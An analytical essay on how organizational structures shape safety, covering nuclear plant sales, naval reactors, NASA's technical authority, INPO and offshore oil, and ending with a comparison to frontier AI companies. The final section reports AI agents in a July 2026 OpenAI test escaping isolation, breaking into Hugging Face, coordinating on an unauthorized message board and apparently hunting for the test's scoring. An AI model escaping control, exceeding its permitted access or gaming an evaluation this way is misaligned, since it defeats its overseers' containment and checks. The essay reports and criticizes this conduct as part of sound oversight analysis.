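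The economist Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that the reactors in the sold group averaged 1.0 unplanned shutdowns a year before the sales and 0.5 afterward. The sales appear to have halved the number. But if the reactors that utilities kept went from 0.9 to 0.6 over the same years, something was improving all the plants. Subtracting one change from the other leaves the part that the sales might explain:

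(0.5 − 1.0) − (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.2 shutdowns a year

The method assumes that without the sales, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' technology and size, but no adjustment can prove that assumption.

Hausman counted initiating events (unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction), fires and the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and also looked at workers' radiation exposure. All of these measures fell at the sold plants relative to the others. Because such events are rare, the estimates are noisy, and Hausman cautiously concludes that the sold plants' record was "if anything, better". The direction held up when she changed the statistical model. Output at the same plants had risen by about 10 percentage points, and more hours of running would normally give more chances for something to go wrong.

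Her explanation is that a shutdown costs a competitive owner more. A utility under the old rules could pass much of the loss on to its customers. If a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $40 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, each idle day costs a competitive owner $960,000 (1,000 × 24 × $40). A two-year shutdown like the one at Davis-Besse would cost about $700 million, whereas the NRC's record fine for that case was $5.45 million.

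The same financial incentive can also work against safety. An owner who loses $960,000 for each day a reactor is shut down has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns, but just as strong a reason not to stop a working reactor for an inspection. Davis-Besse's managers put off inspecting the reactor lid partly to get the plant running again. None of Hausman's measures would have detected the corrosion while it was hidden. Hausman says her explanation depends on a regulator able to shut an unsafe plant. She also thinks owners' incentives are inadequate because the law limits what they pay after a catastrophe, and she warns that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

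### The correction

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reexamined the research on initiating events and corrected what they considered errors in its data and methods. The apparent benefit of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009 or ended the data before 2008. Hausman responded to their criticisms in a two-page *Comment* (2019).

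The claim that the sales made reactors safer now looks weak, because a real improvement in management should not depend so heavily on two years. But Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales made reactors more dangerous, which people had feared. Their correction concerns only initiating events, so it does not change Hausman's results on fires, enforcement and radiation exposure. Those results are also thin evidence. Enforcement actions, for example, depend partly on how strict the inspectors are.

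We can't learn much about public ownership from either side's results, because most of the sellers were already private companies. The sales changed how the owner earned money and moved reactors from utilities that often had only one or two to companies that specialized in running them, so any gain might come from experience rather than competition. Both groups had the same regulator and INPO evaluations throughout. The evidence suggests that ownership matters little when those checks are in place, but it doesn't show what owners would do without them.

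The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large utility owned by the federal government, allows a rough comparison of public and private ownership because it operates under the same rules as private American utilities. It has no shareholders. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the cables that controlled the reactors. In 1985 TVA shut down all five of its operating reactors because of safety problems, and one of them did not restart until 2007. The worst American accident of the period, at Three Mile Island, happened at a privately owned plant. TVA's record can't show that public utilities are worse in general, but it does show that removing the profit motive was not enough to prevent serious safety problems.

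### Airlines, railroads and British reactors

While the American sales were under way, the NRC paid for a study, by a team led from the University of Wisconsin, of industries that had been through similar changes. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001) covers American airlines and railroads and British nuclear power. In all three industries, the government had loosened control of prices or ownership but kept its safety rules. The team read published research and interviewed managers, regulators and union representatives.

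Airlines and railroads generally had better safety records after deregulation than before. Railroads halved their workforce but increased their yearly investment in track fivefold, and accidents caused by bad track became less common. One study of airlines found that they went longer between engine overhauls without more engine failures. The team concluded that competition could be compatible with safety where safety also brought in revenue, as well-maintained track does for a railroad.

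The problems arose elsewhere. Mergers combined companies with different habits, investigators of major rail accidents cited fatigue and short staffing, and there was concern that railroad workers were reporting fewer of the problems they saw. In both the air and rail industries, poor profits were associated with safety problems, most clearly among small companies that were losing money. This fits Hausman's warning about plants near closure, since the wish to protect future profits can only motivate a company that expects to have some.

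The British case is the most relevant because the state sold reactors to private owners. With competition approaching, managers paid closer attention to the regulator's requirements and to the reliability of their equipment. They also cut staff heavily and brought in contractors. The regulator worried that the companies were losing people who knew the plants, so it added a condition to every reactor's license that let it review major reorganizations in advance. Britain's nuclear inspectorate had hired more staff before the sale, whereas the US aviation regulator had lost staff and money around the time of deregulation and later found that it had too few people for the extra work.

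The team warned against expecting the same results in American nuclear power. Aviation had been getting safer for decades, which could have hidden some harm from deregulation, and British reactors had received large subsidies in the years after the sale. The second caution proved apt in September 2002, when British Energy, the private company that owned the newer reactors, ran short of cash and needed an emergency government loan.

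The state had kept its fuel and reprocessing business at Sellafield, in northwest England. In 1999 it emerged that workers there had falsified measurements on fuel pellets for a Japanese customer. The private reactors had financial problems, but this falsification happened under state ownership.

### How much a clean record proves

Economists can study fires and shutdowns because there are enough of them to count. Reactor accidents are so rare that a comparison has to rely on a few events or none. Suppose that accidents happen at a constant rate λ per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). The usual way to find the highest rate that a clean record allows is to ask when such a record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

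e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

At 95 percent confidence, the 5,400 reactor-years that NASA reported in 2003 are compatible with a true rate of up to one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. By December 2024 the total had passed 7,600, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which lowers the limit to about one in 2,500. The Navy was then operating 97 reactors, and at that rate its fleet would average one accident about every 26 years. The true rate could be far lower.

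The commercial fleet has a similar amount of experience. The Energy Information Administration's *U.S. nuclear industry* lists 94 operating reactors in March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years. That makes roughly 4,100 reactor-years, and closed plants would add several hundred more. Because the fleet has had one accident, Three Mile Island, its limit is 4.74 ÷ T instead of 3 ÷ T, or about one accident per 870 reactor-years.

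The gap between one in 2,500 and one in 870 is large, but these are the worst rates consistent with the records, not estimates of the actual rates. If both fleets had the same rate and there had been one accident between them, the chance of it happening at a commercial reactor would be about 35 percent (4,100 ÷ 11,700), so one commercial accident doesn't prove that the rates differ. It would be fair to add the 1966 partial meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor. With equal rates, the chance that both accidents would happen at commercial reactors is about 12 percent (0.35²), which is more suggestive but could still easily be luck.

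The definition of an accident matters at least as much. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) records the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion* as submarines lost at sea, whose fuel could lie in seawater for centuries without releasing radioactive material. This classification is reasonable if the danger in question is radiation. Counting the *Thresher* because its reactor shut down when the crew needed it most would give the Navy one event and a limit of about one in 1,600. The unit of time also makes the Navy's record look better, because a warship's reactor is often shut down in port, whereas a commercial one runs at or near full power for most of the year.

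The Navy's record is still impressive. Its reports of small faults, its examinations and the GAO's fourteen-month review are better evidence of a safe program than its count of zero reactor accidents, because there are thousands of small events to look at. But the absence of accidents alone can't show that the Navy's reactors are safer than the utilities', let alone that state ownership is the reason.

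### State programs with bad records

Several state-owned programs under other managers and governments are serious counterexamples to the claim that state ownership makes technology safe.

SL-1, the small Army reactor whose accident the Navy uses in its training, was a prototype for powering remote Arctic radar stations. The Atomic Energy Commission owned it, Argonne designed it, the firm Combustion Engineering ran it and the armed services supplied the crew. On the night of 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting its control rods after a holiday shutdown. The job required lifting the central rod about four inches by hand, and one of them lifted it about twenty. Power surged within a few thousandths of a second, water flashed to steam, and the explosion threw the reactor vessel upward. All three men died, so nobody could say why the rod went so far. But the design allowed a single rod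 to start the reactor, a serious fault in itself. The people in charge knew that the rods had been sticking and that pieces of the boron that helped keep the reactor shut down had come loose, but they kept the reactor in service.

The plants that made material for nuclear weapons are an even closer comparison with Naval Reactors, because the same agency owned them and hired private firms to run them. General Electric ran the Navy's Knolls laboratory and, until the mid-1960s, the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium plants. The people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. At the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so it had no profit to protect. In 1988 Congress published a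 DuPont memorandum listing 30 serious reactor incidents going back to 1957, most of them unknown to the public. The following year FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made the plutonium cores of warheads, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not regulate the government's nuclear weapons plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Energy Department, set the production quotas, wrote the safety rules and decided whether anyone had broken them. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside overseer that could investigate and recommend but not issue orders. Cleaning up Hanford alone will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Part of that cost comes from the work itself, since extracting plutonium means dissolving used fuel in acid, which leaves dangerous liquid waste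 whoever does it. Still, Mueller and colleagues can point to two naval shipyards that closed in 1996 without an expensive radioactive cleanup.

At Chernobyl, pressure to produce electricity directly affected the accident. The operators had planned a test for the afternoon of 25 April 1986, but the grid controller in Kiev needed the power and made them wait about nine hours, so the test fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The Soviet Union did not set up a separate nuclear regulator until 1983. Moscow first announced the accident on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout.

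In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. American and Russian scientists then mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the biological weapons program who later moved to the United States, gave a secondhand account of the cause. He said that a worker had removed a clogged filter from a drying machine's exhaust and left a note, but nobody recorded the removal in the logbook and the next shift started the machine. The program violated a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed, so no outside inspector could ever have visited.

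| Program | Who judged its safety | Secrecy | Pressure to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Its owner, the Atomic Energy Commission | Limited | Little |
| US weapons plants | The agency that set their quotas | Heavy | Heavy, especially in the early Cold War |
| Chernobyl | A new and weak state regulator | Heavy, even toward operators | Heavy |
| Sverdlovsk | The military | Almost total | Heavy, by Alibek's account |
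| Naval Reactors | Mostly itself | Heavy toward the public, slight inside the program | Real, but the director could refuse |

The last row of the table shows that secrecy and self-regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because the Navy also classifies its requirements and mostly judges its own reactors. But the Navy spreads bad news inside its program. When a valve is slow on one submarine, other ships read a report about it, whereas the men at Chernobyl had never heard what caused the accident at Leningrad. SL-1 doesn't fit the pattern, since it had no quota and few secrets. It looks more like a case of the divided responsibility Rickover warned about, because four organizations were involved and none of them fixed a known fault.

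Another possible explanation is that the people who ran the Navy's program would suffer from its failures. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program points out that a crew lives close to its reactor and depends on it for air, water and heat. The crew of the Soviet submarine *K-19* also lived beside a reactor and depended on it, but had no power over the people who sent the boat to sea. In July 1961 a reactor on *K-19* lost its coolant in the North Atlantic. The boat had no backup cooling system, so sailors went into the reactor compartment to build one, and eight of them died of radiation within weeks.

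The US Navy also has to satisfy people it does not command. Its nuclear ships call at more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, and a reactor accident could close many of those ports to its ships. People living near Hanford and Sverdlovsk, by contrast, did not know what was happening there and could not have refused it.

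## Attempts to copy successful safety systems

If the Navy's safety record comes from its methods rather than from state ownership, other organizations should be able to copy those methods, although Rickover doubted that copying only some of them would work. NASA and the nuclear utilities have borrowed from the Navy, and the offshore oil industry then borrowed from the utilities.

### NASA's warrant holders

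In October 2003, two months after the *Columbia* board reported, the House Science Committee heard from Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE, the Aerospace Corporation and the chemical company DuPont, all organizations that NASA might imitate. Admiral Harold Gehman, who had chaired the board, told the committee that cost and schedule pressure would return within 18 months. He wanted a process that would settle safety disputes without top managers having to step in. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, the committee's chairman thought NASA's first ideas fell "significantly short of the mark".

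It was not obvious what NASA should copy. In *Improving Performance of the System Safety Function at Marshall Space Flight Center*, Kiessling, Tippett and Shivers compared the four organizations with a list of recommended features, such as committed managers, an independent safety office and enough money. DuPont and SUBSAFE had every feature, though DuPont had also run the troubled reactors at Savannah River. Naval Reactors lacked only the independent safety office. Heavy reliance on statements the organizations' officials had prepared for Congress weakens the comparison.

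NASA adopted a system close to that of NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding command, which appoints expert engineers as "technical warrant holders" who are independent of the program managers they support. In August 2004 NASA named Admiral Walter Cantrell as its Independent Technical Authority, and that November it settled on a permanent arrangement under its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, who owned the agency's technical requirements. By spring 2005 he had given warrants to 44 experts, who could decide technical questions in their fields without asking him. Their funding came from separate accounts, and the Shuttle could not fly without Geveden's signature. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that he and his experts had about 300 waiver requests to review before the next flight, compared with 6,000 waivers associated with *Columbia*.

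The board had wanted NASA headquarters to direct all the Shuttle's safety staff, but NASA disagreed and kept them under the directors of its centers. The Return to Flight Task Group, an outside panel that checked the reforms, reported in August 2005 that NASA had instead reduced the share of the program's safety spending that Shuttle managers controlled, from about 99 percent to about 70 percent. The program's safety manager still reported to the head of the Shuttle program and still cast the safety vote on the team that managed each mission.

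NASA's centers argued that they could manage technical authority better than headquarters, and some safety staff resented handing authority over standards and waivers to engineers. The dispute lasted so long that the new system took effect just as the Shuttle was preparing to fly, and people were unsure who was responsible for what. The task group accepted NASA's plan but called the results mixed, and thought the plan should be judged mainly by whether the authority lasted.

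Seven of the task group's members, including Rickover's former deputy William Wegner, were much harsher. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) complained in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that Shuttle managers accepted "best effort" in place of meeting requirements. At a review in February 2005, a senior manager said that some items would fly uncertified, and nobody at the table objected. The external tank's managers listed its shortcomings in a special document, which they said would make waivers unnecessary. So the fall in waivers may partly reflect a new reluctance to ask for them.

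NASA also changed the launch date 14 times between February 2003 and July 2005, and the new date was always less than a year away. Engineers told the task group that they would have chosen different repairs if they had known how long the Shuttle would stay grounded. The seven members also found that NASA showed little interest in other organizations' accidents. The Navy was teaching its staff about *Challenger*, but NASA's human spaceflight programs did not use the case.

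*Discovery* finally flew on 26 July 2005. A large piece of foam came off its tank but missed the orbiter, and NASA grounded the fleet for almost another year.

### The revised technical authority

By then NASA had a new administrator, Michael Griffin, who abolished the warrants in 2006. Technical authority moved to the engineering departments of NASA's centers, which was roughly what the centers had wanted. The technical authority now certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe flight, the program manager certifies that the program has met them, and the safety office checks the program manager's claim. The engineers and the program manager report through separate chains that meet only in the administrator's office. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the system has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and applies to every spaceflight program.

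A difficult case arose under the revised system in June 2006, when the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the new chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, opposed the next Shuttle launch because foam could still come off the tank. O'Connor had earlier deferred to the Shuttle's managers about pictures of *Columbia*'s wing. Griffin overruled both men, and they took the matter no further because the crew of a damaged Shuttle could now shelter in the space station. *Discovery* flew safely in July.

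The objection had reached the top of NASA and gone on record, a clear improvement on 2003. But the man who made the decision was also responsible for finishing the space station before the Shuttle retired.

After *Columbia*, the Shuttle flew 22 times without losing a crew. Even with a 2 percent chance of disaster on each flight, it would have done so about 64 percent of the time (0.98²² ≈ 0.64), so those flights are weak evidence that the reforms worked.

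The Starliner flight of 2024 is more informative. In a blog post, the management scholar Roberto (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that technical authorities felt managers undervalued or ignored their views on how to bring the astronauts home. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?" The program did more analysis only after officials outside it stepped in, but the doubters eventually got their way. The Space Review reported that Isaacman later said "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

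Susan Helms, another of the seven critics of 2005, chaired the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel when it returned to the subject of technical authority in February 2026. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the panel said technical authority requires independence from cost and schedule, the same standards in every program, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. The panel worried that changes of leadership, departing staff and uncertain budgets would weaken NASA's oversight. More than twenty years after the *Columbia* report, NASA still has a technical authority, but its strength depends a good deal on who is in charge.

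### Naval officers at INPO

The nuclear utilities hired people from the Navy but never adopted its organizational structure. In his testimony after Three Mile Island, Rickover suggested that utilities jointly set up a central technical organization, because each had too few experts of its own. They were already planning one, so it is hard to say how much his suggestion mattered.

INPO's first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear submarine. His successor from 1984 to 1998 was Zack Pate, who wrote the letter about Peach Bottom and had also commanded a nuclear submarine. Two retired admirals, James Ellis and Robert Willard, ran INPO for most of the years between 2005 and 2019. Many of its evaluators, and many of the operators they watched, had also trained in the nuclear Navy.

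These people brought habits that do not need military command, such as watching crews at work and reporting privately to the chief executive. Their effect on chief executives may have been the most important. Michael Morris, who ran the utility American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

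The utilities did not copy the Navy's power to give orders. The director of Naval Reactors can refuse to let a new reactor start, whereas Pate could only describe Peach Bottom's failings to the company's board and hope it would act. The industry also kept its reactors, which were larger and less forgiving than the Navy's.

Rickover seems to have thought a private utility could be good enough. In 1983 the company that ran Three Mile Island asked him to assess its managers because it wanted to restart the undamaged reactor. He judged them competent to run it safely. This is in some tension with his warning against copying only part of his system.

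### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* and killing eleven workers. Oil escaped for 87 days. President Obama's commission on the accident invited two INPO officials to a meeting in August. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said any similar body for oil would supplement strong federal regulation. Utility executives encouraged the idea. Morris thought a body like INPO would have spread lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

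In January 2011 the commission recommended that the industry set up its own safety institute. It warned against putting the institute inside the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes many of the industry's technical standards but is also its main lobbying group. Two months later the API announced the Center for Offshore Safety, which would be part of the API.

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
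|---|---|---|
| Parent body | None; a separate group lobbies for the industry | The API |
| Who examines a member | INPO's own team, with people on loan from other utilities | An audit firm that the center accredits and the member hires |
| What they examine | How people run the plant | The company's system for managing safety |
| What a good member gets | A high grade, praise from its peers and cheaper insurance | A certificate |
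| Who belongs | Every utility with a reactor | Some of the companies that work offshore |

The center therefore copied INPO's promise of industry-wide learning but left out most of what puts pressure on a utility. An auditor who works for a fee has reason to keep the client happy, and a chief executive cannot learn from a certificate how the company compares with its rivals. In 2016 a National Academies committee still wanted an offshore safety body that was independent of the API and included every company in the industry.

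The Minerals Management Service, the regulator at the time of the accident, had its own weakness because it both policed offshore safety and collected the government's income from oil. The Interior Department then split the agency, and since 2013 its new safety bureau has required operators to have outside auditors check their safety management. The center accredits these auditors, much as the NRC relies on INPO to accredit training. This gives the center some public authority, but only over the auditors.

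Other oil companies shared some of the consequences of BP's accident. From May to October 2010, the U.S. government suspended deepwater drilling by all companies, including those with good records. But the suspension lasted only five months, while Three Mile Island hurt the nuclear industry for decades. Oil companies could also drill in Brazil or West Africa, whereas a utility cannot move its reactor. BP paid most of the more than $60 billion in costs, and no law required its competitors to contribute, as reactor owners must when another owner has an accident.

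This difference can change whether self-policing pays. In the earlier example, a $10 million repair removed a 1 percent chance of an accident. The owner's expected loss was $5 million and the other 25 companies' was $25 million, so the industry had good reason to insist on the repair. If an accident would cost each of the others only $10 million, their combined expected loss falls to $2.5 million (0.01 × 25 × $10 million). The expected loss for all the companies, including the owner, would then be $7.5 million, which is less than the cost of the repair.

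Oil companies also had more reason to keep information from one another, since they compete over geology and drilling methods. The utilities that founded INPO mostly had their own territories and seldom competed for customers. BP also largely insured itself, so no insurer could raise its premiums after a bad audit.

The American part of the Gulf has had no blowout of that size since, but such blowouts were already rare, so this is weak evidence for the center. Four large oil companies also paid for equipment to cap a runaway well, so some of the improvement is in limiting the next accident rather than preventing it. The offshore case fits the view that firms need a shared fate and a strong regulator, but we can't tell from it which mattered more, or whether a center outside the API would have done better under the same conditions.

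### Reactor startups outside the club

INPO now faces a similar difficulty in its own industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported in April that only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot program for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join during the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. The others either did not reply or did not say whether they would join.

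Their reasons were partly practical. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to adopt INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. INPO developed its methods on large conventional plants, and most of the new companies have never built a reactor. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said these businesses question any expense that does not directly add to profit and have not seen what INPO does for reliability.

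That reliability is also worth less for a small reactor. An idle day that costs the owner of a 1,000-megawatt plant $960,000 would cost the owner of a 10-megawatt plant only $9,600. INPO membership would have to cost small plants much less for the same commercial argument to hold. Hausman's warning about owners near closure suggests that a company that may run out of investors' money before it sells any power also has less future income to protect.

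Jack Devanney, an engineer behind the reactor startup ThorCon, has another objection, which is that the big utilities control INPO and don't want to welcome competitors. He admires INPO's inspectors, though, and argues that the NRC could disappear without harming how plants operate, because Price-Anderson already makes reactor owners insure one another. Peach Bottom, where INPO's warnings changed little until the NRC stepped in, is strong evidence against this argument. Devanney's complaint about control is easier to accept, because utility executives do govern INPO. To fix that problem, he proposes having inspectors work for insurers.

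Despite this reluctance, INPO's supplier program had 11 members in April and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. It was also inviting newcomers to join an advisory committee that could change how it works. Some startups that plan to own and run their reactors want INPO's help training operators.

Even so, the NRC was relying on a safety culture that developed in companies belonging to INPO, and some of the new companies had not joined. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described INPO as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and justified fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. A startup with an Energy Department authorization could at first be outside both INPO and the NRC's licensing system. The utilities of 1979 had just seen one company's accident threaten all of them. The startups have had no such experience, so their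 hesitation to join suggests that a voluntary group may hold together better when its members remember an accident than when they only know one could happen.

### What the copies have in common

INPO is the only copy here with a long record of clear improvement, and other causes also contributed to it. The table therefore separates conditions that appear in several attempts from those that appear in only one.

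| Condition | Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside can stop the work, and is willing to | The NRC did at Peach Bottom; NASA's engineers could object, but the administrator decided | Two |
| Companies lose heavily, and for a long time, from one another's accidents | Strong among utilities, weaker offshore and among startups | Three, none of which isolates it |
| The checkers' parent body has no competing purpose | NASA's centers and the API both had one | Two, both partial failures |
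| Leaders keep supporting the change after the accident fades | NASA replaced its warrant system within two years; SUBSAFE needed a review in the 1980s | Two |
| Experienced people move across with the methods | Naval officers at INPO | One |
| An insurer charges badly run members more | INPO and the utilities' own insurer | One |

Two of the conditions are supported only by INPO's example and could be incidental, since the utilities had so many other reasons to improve. Hiring naval officers is at least a plausible cause, because much of what the Navy knows is habit that can't be learned from a procedure manual. The startups may soon provide a second example of insurance as an incentive. Insurers already consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so a company that sees no other reason to join INPO may find one when it applies for a policy.

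## Which of these features AI companies have

Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, are in much the same position as the reactor startups, except that they have no INPO to join. Seven features recur in the safer programs: someone who can stop the work and isn't responsible for revenue, routes for dissent, a habit of learning from accidents, outside inspectors with real access, consequences that competitors share, a regulator that can step in if needed, and tested knowledge of the hazard. Evidence on whether AI companies have these features improved greatly in 2026, partly because some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test.

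### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that use a model and other software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. The agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test.

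OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later let outsiders investigate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, sent two staff members, who worked with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. The investigators had six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). By comparison, the government's auditors spent fourteen months in the Navy's reactor laboratories, where there had been no accident.

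OpenAI's own report promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. These are technical fixes, whereas the *Columbia* investigators would have wanted to know who had approved the test and what doubts they had heard. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had reflected little on its decision making and safety culture.

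California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claimed the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

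According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, although it had made only 27 of those cases public. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, OpenAI is at least keeping records of these incidents, as the Navy does of much smaller faults. But the Navy sends its reports to other ships, and no public rule obliged OpenAI to tell other AI companies about the fifty or more incidents it had kept to itself.

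A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. As passed, a loss of control must be reported only if someone dies or is hurt, though the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Naval Reactors requires reports of much smaller problems, such as a valve that closes slowly.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

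In the autumn of 2026, METR assessed Anthropic in much more depth, looking at how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Models that help to build their successors could improve faster than anyone can check them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that on well-specified tasks the models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

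The public can read that conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, and METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

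INPO also keeps its evaluations secret, so secrecy alone is not the problem. But a plant's insurer and NRC inspectors can read the findings, and every chief executive in the industry hears the grade. No American regulator automatically receives the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised the company for allowing the investigation and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

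Anthropic's August risk report, which had a public and a private version, shows why an outside reader is useful. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company privately put its central estimate just under a factor of two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions were true, but someone who read only the public one would have had little idea how close the company was to doubling its pace.

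Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the statement, but Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

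METR had also disagreed with the company in public before, which shows some independence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey about how people used the models.

### The seven features

Some employees of AI companies are also worried. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down, and that keeping a model internal does not make it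 safe. The sources are too few to show what thousands of employees think, but they do show that there is a serious argument within the companies.

| Feature | What AI companies have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can stop the work and does not answer for revenue | A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release | An equivalent for training and internal tests, where the July break-in began |
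| Routes for dissent | Lively internal debate, and anonymous reporting channels that California requires | Any public record of how a company settled a dispute |
| Learning from failures | OpenAI published a report and let METR investigate | Routine sharing; by California's count, OpenAI disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents |
| Outside inspectors with access | METR has seen non-public information at four companies | A right to enter, and a say over what the company removes |
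| Shared consequences | Some damage to the whole industry's reputation | A levy, an insurer or a shutdown that would affect every company |
| A regulator in reserve | State attorneys general can investigate and sue | A federal regulator that can block a model |
| Tested knowledge of the hazard | Tests of each major model, by companies and outsiders | Failure rates, and independent checks of most safety research |

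Every row has an entry in the middle column, which would not have been true a few years ago. The features a company can provide by itself are further along than those that depend on others.

### Who can stop a test

OpenAI's arrangement looks closest to what the *Columbia* investigators wanted. Under terms it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, a safety committee of its nonprofit board can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the company that sells the products, though the nonprofit's other directors did at the time. Anthropic set up a trust to choose a majority of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. But under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether safeguards were good enough.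 NASA's administrator was in a similar position in 2006, when he overruled his safety chief while also being responsible for finishing the space station.

Power over releases also takes effect late. The director of Naval Reactors personally authorizes a new reactor's first start, because that is when the danger begins. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is probably when staff first let it use tools and run on the company's own computers, months before any customer sees it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a committee that reviews releases would not necessarily have known about the test.

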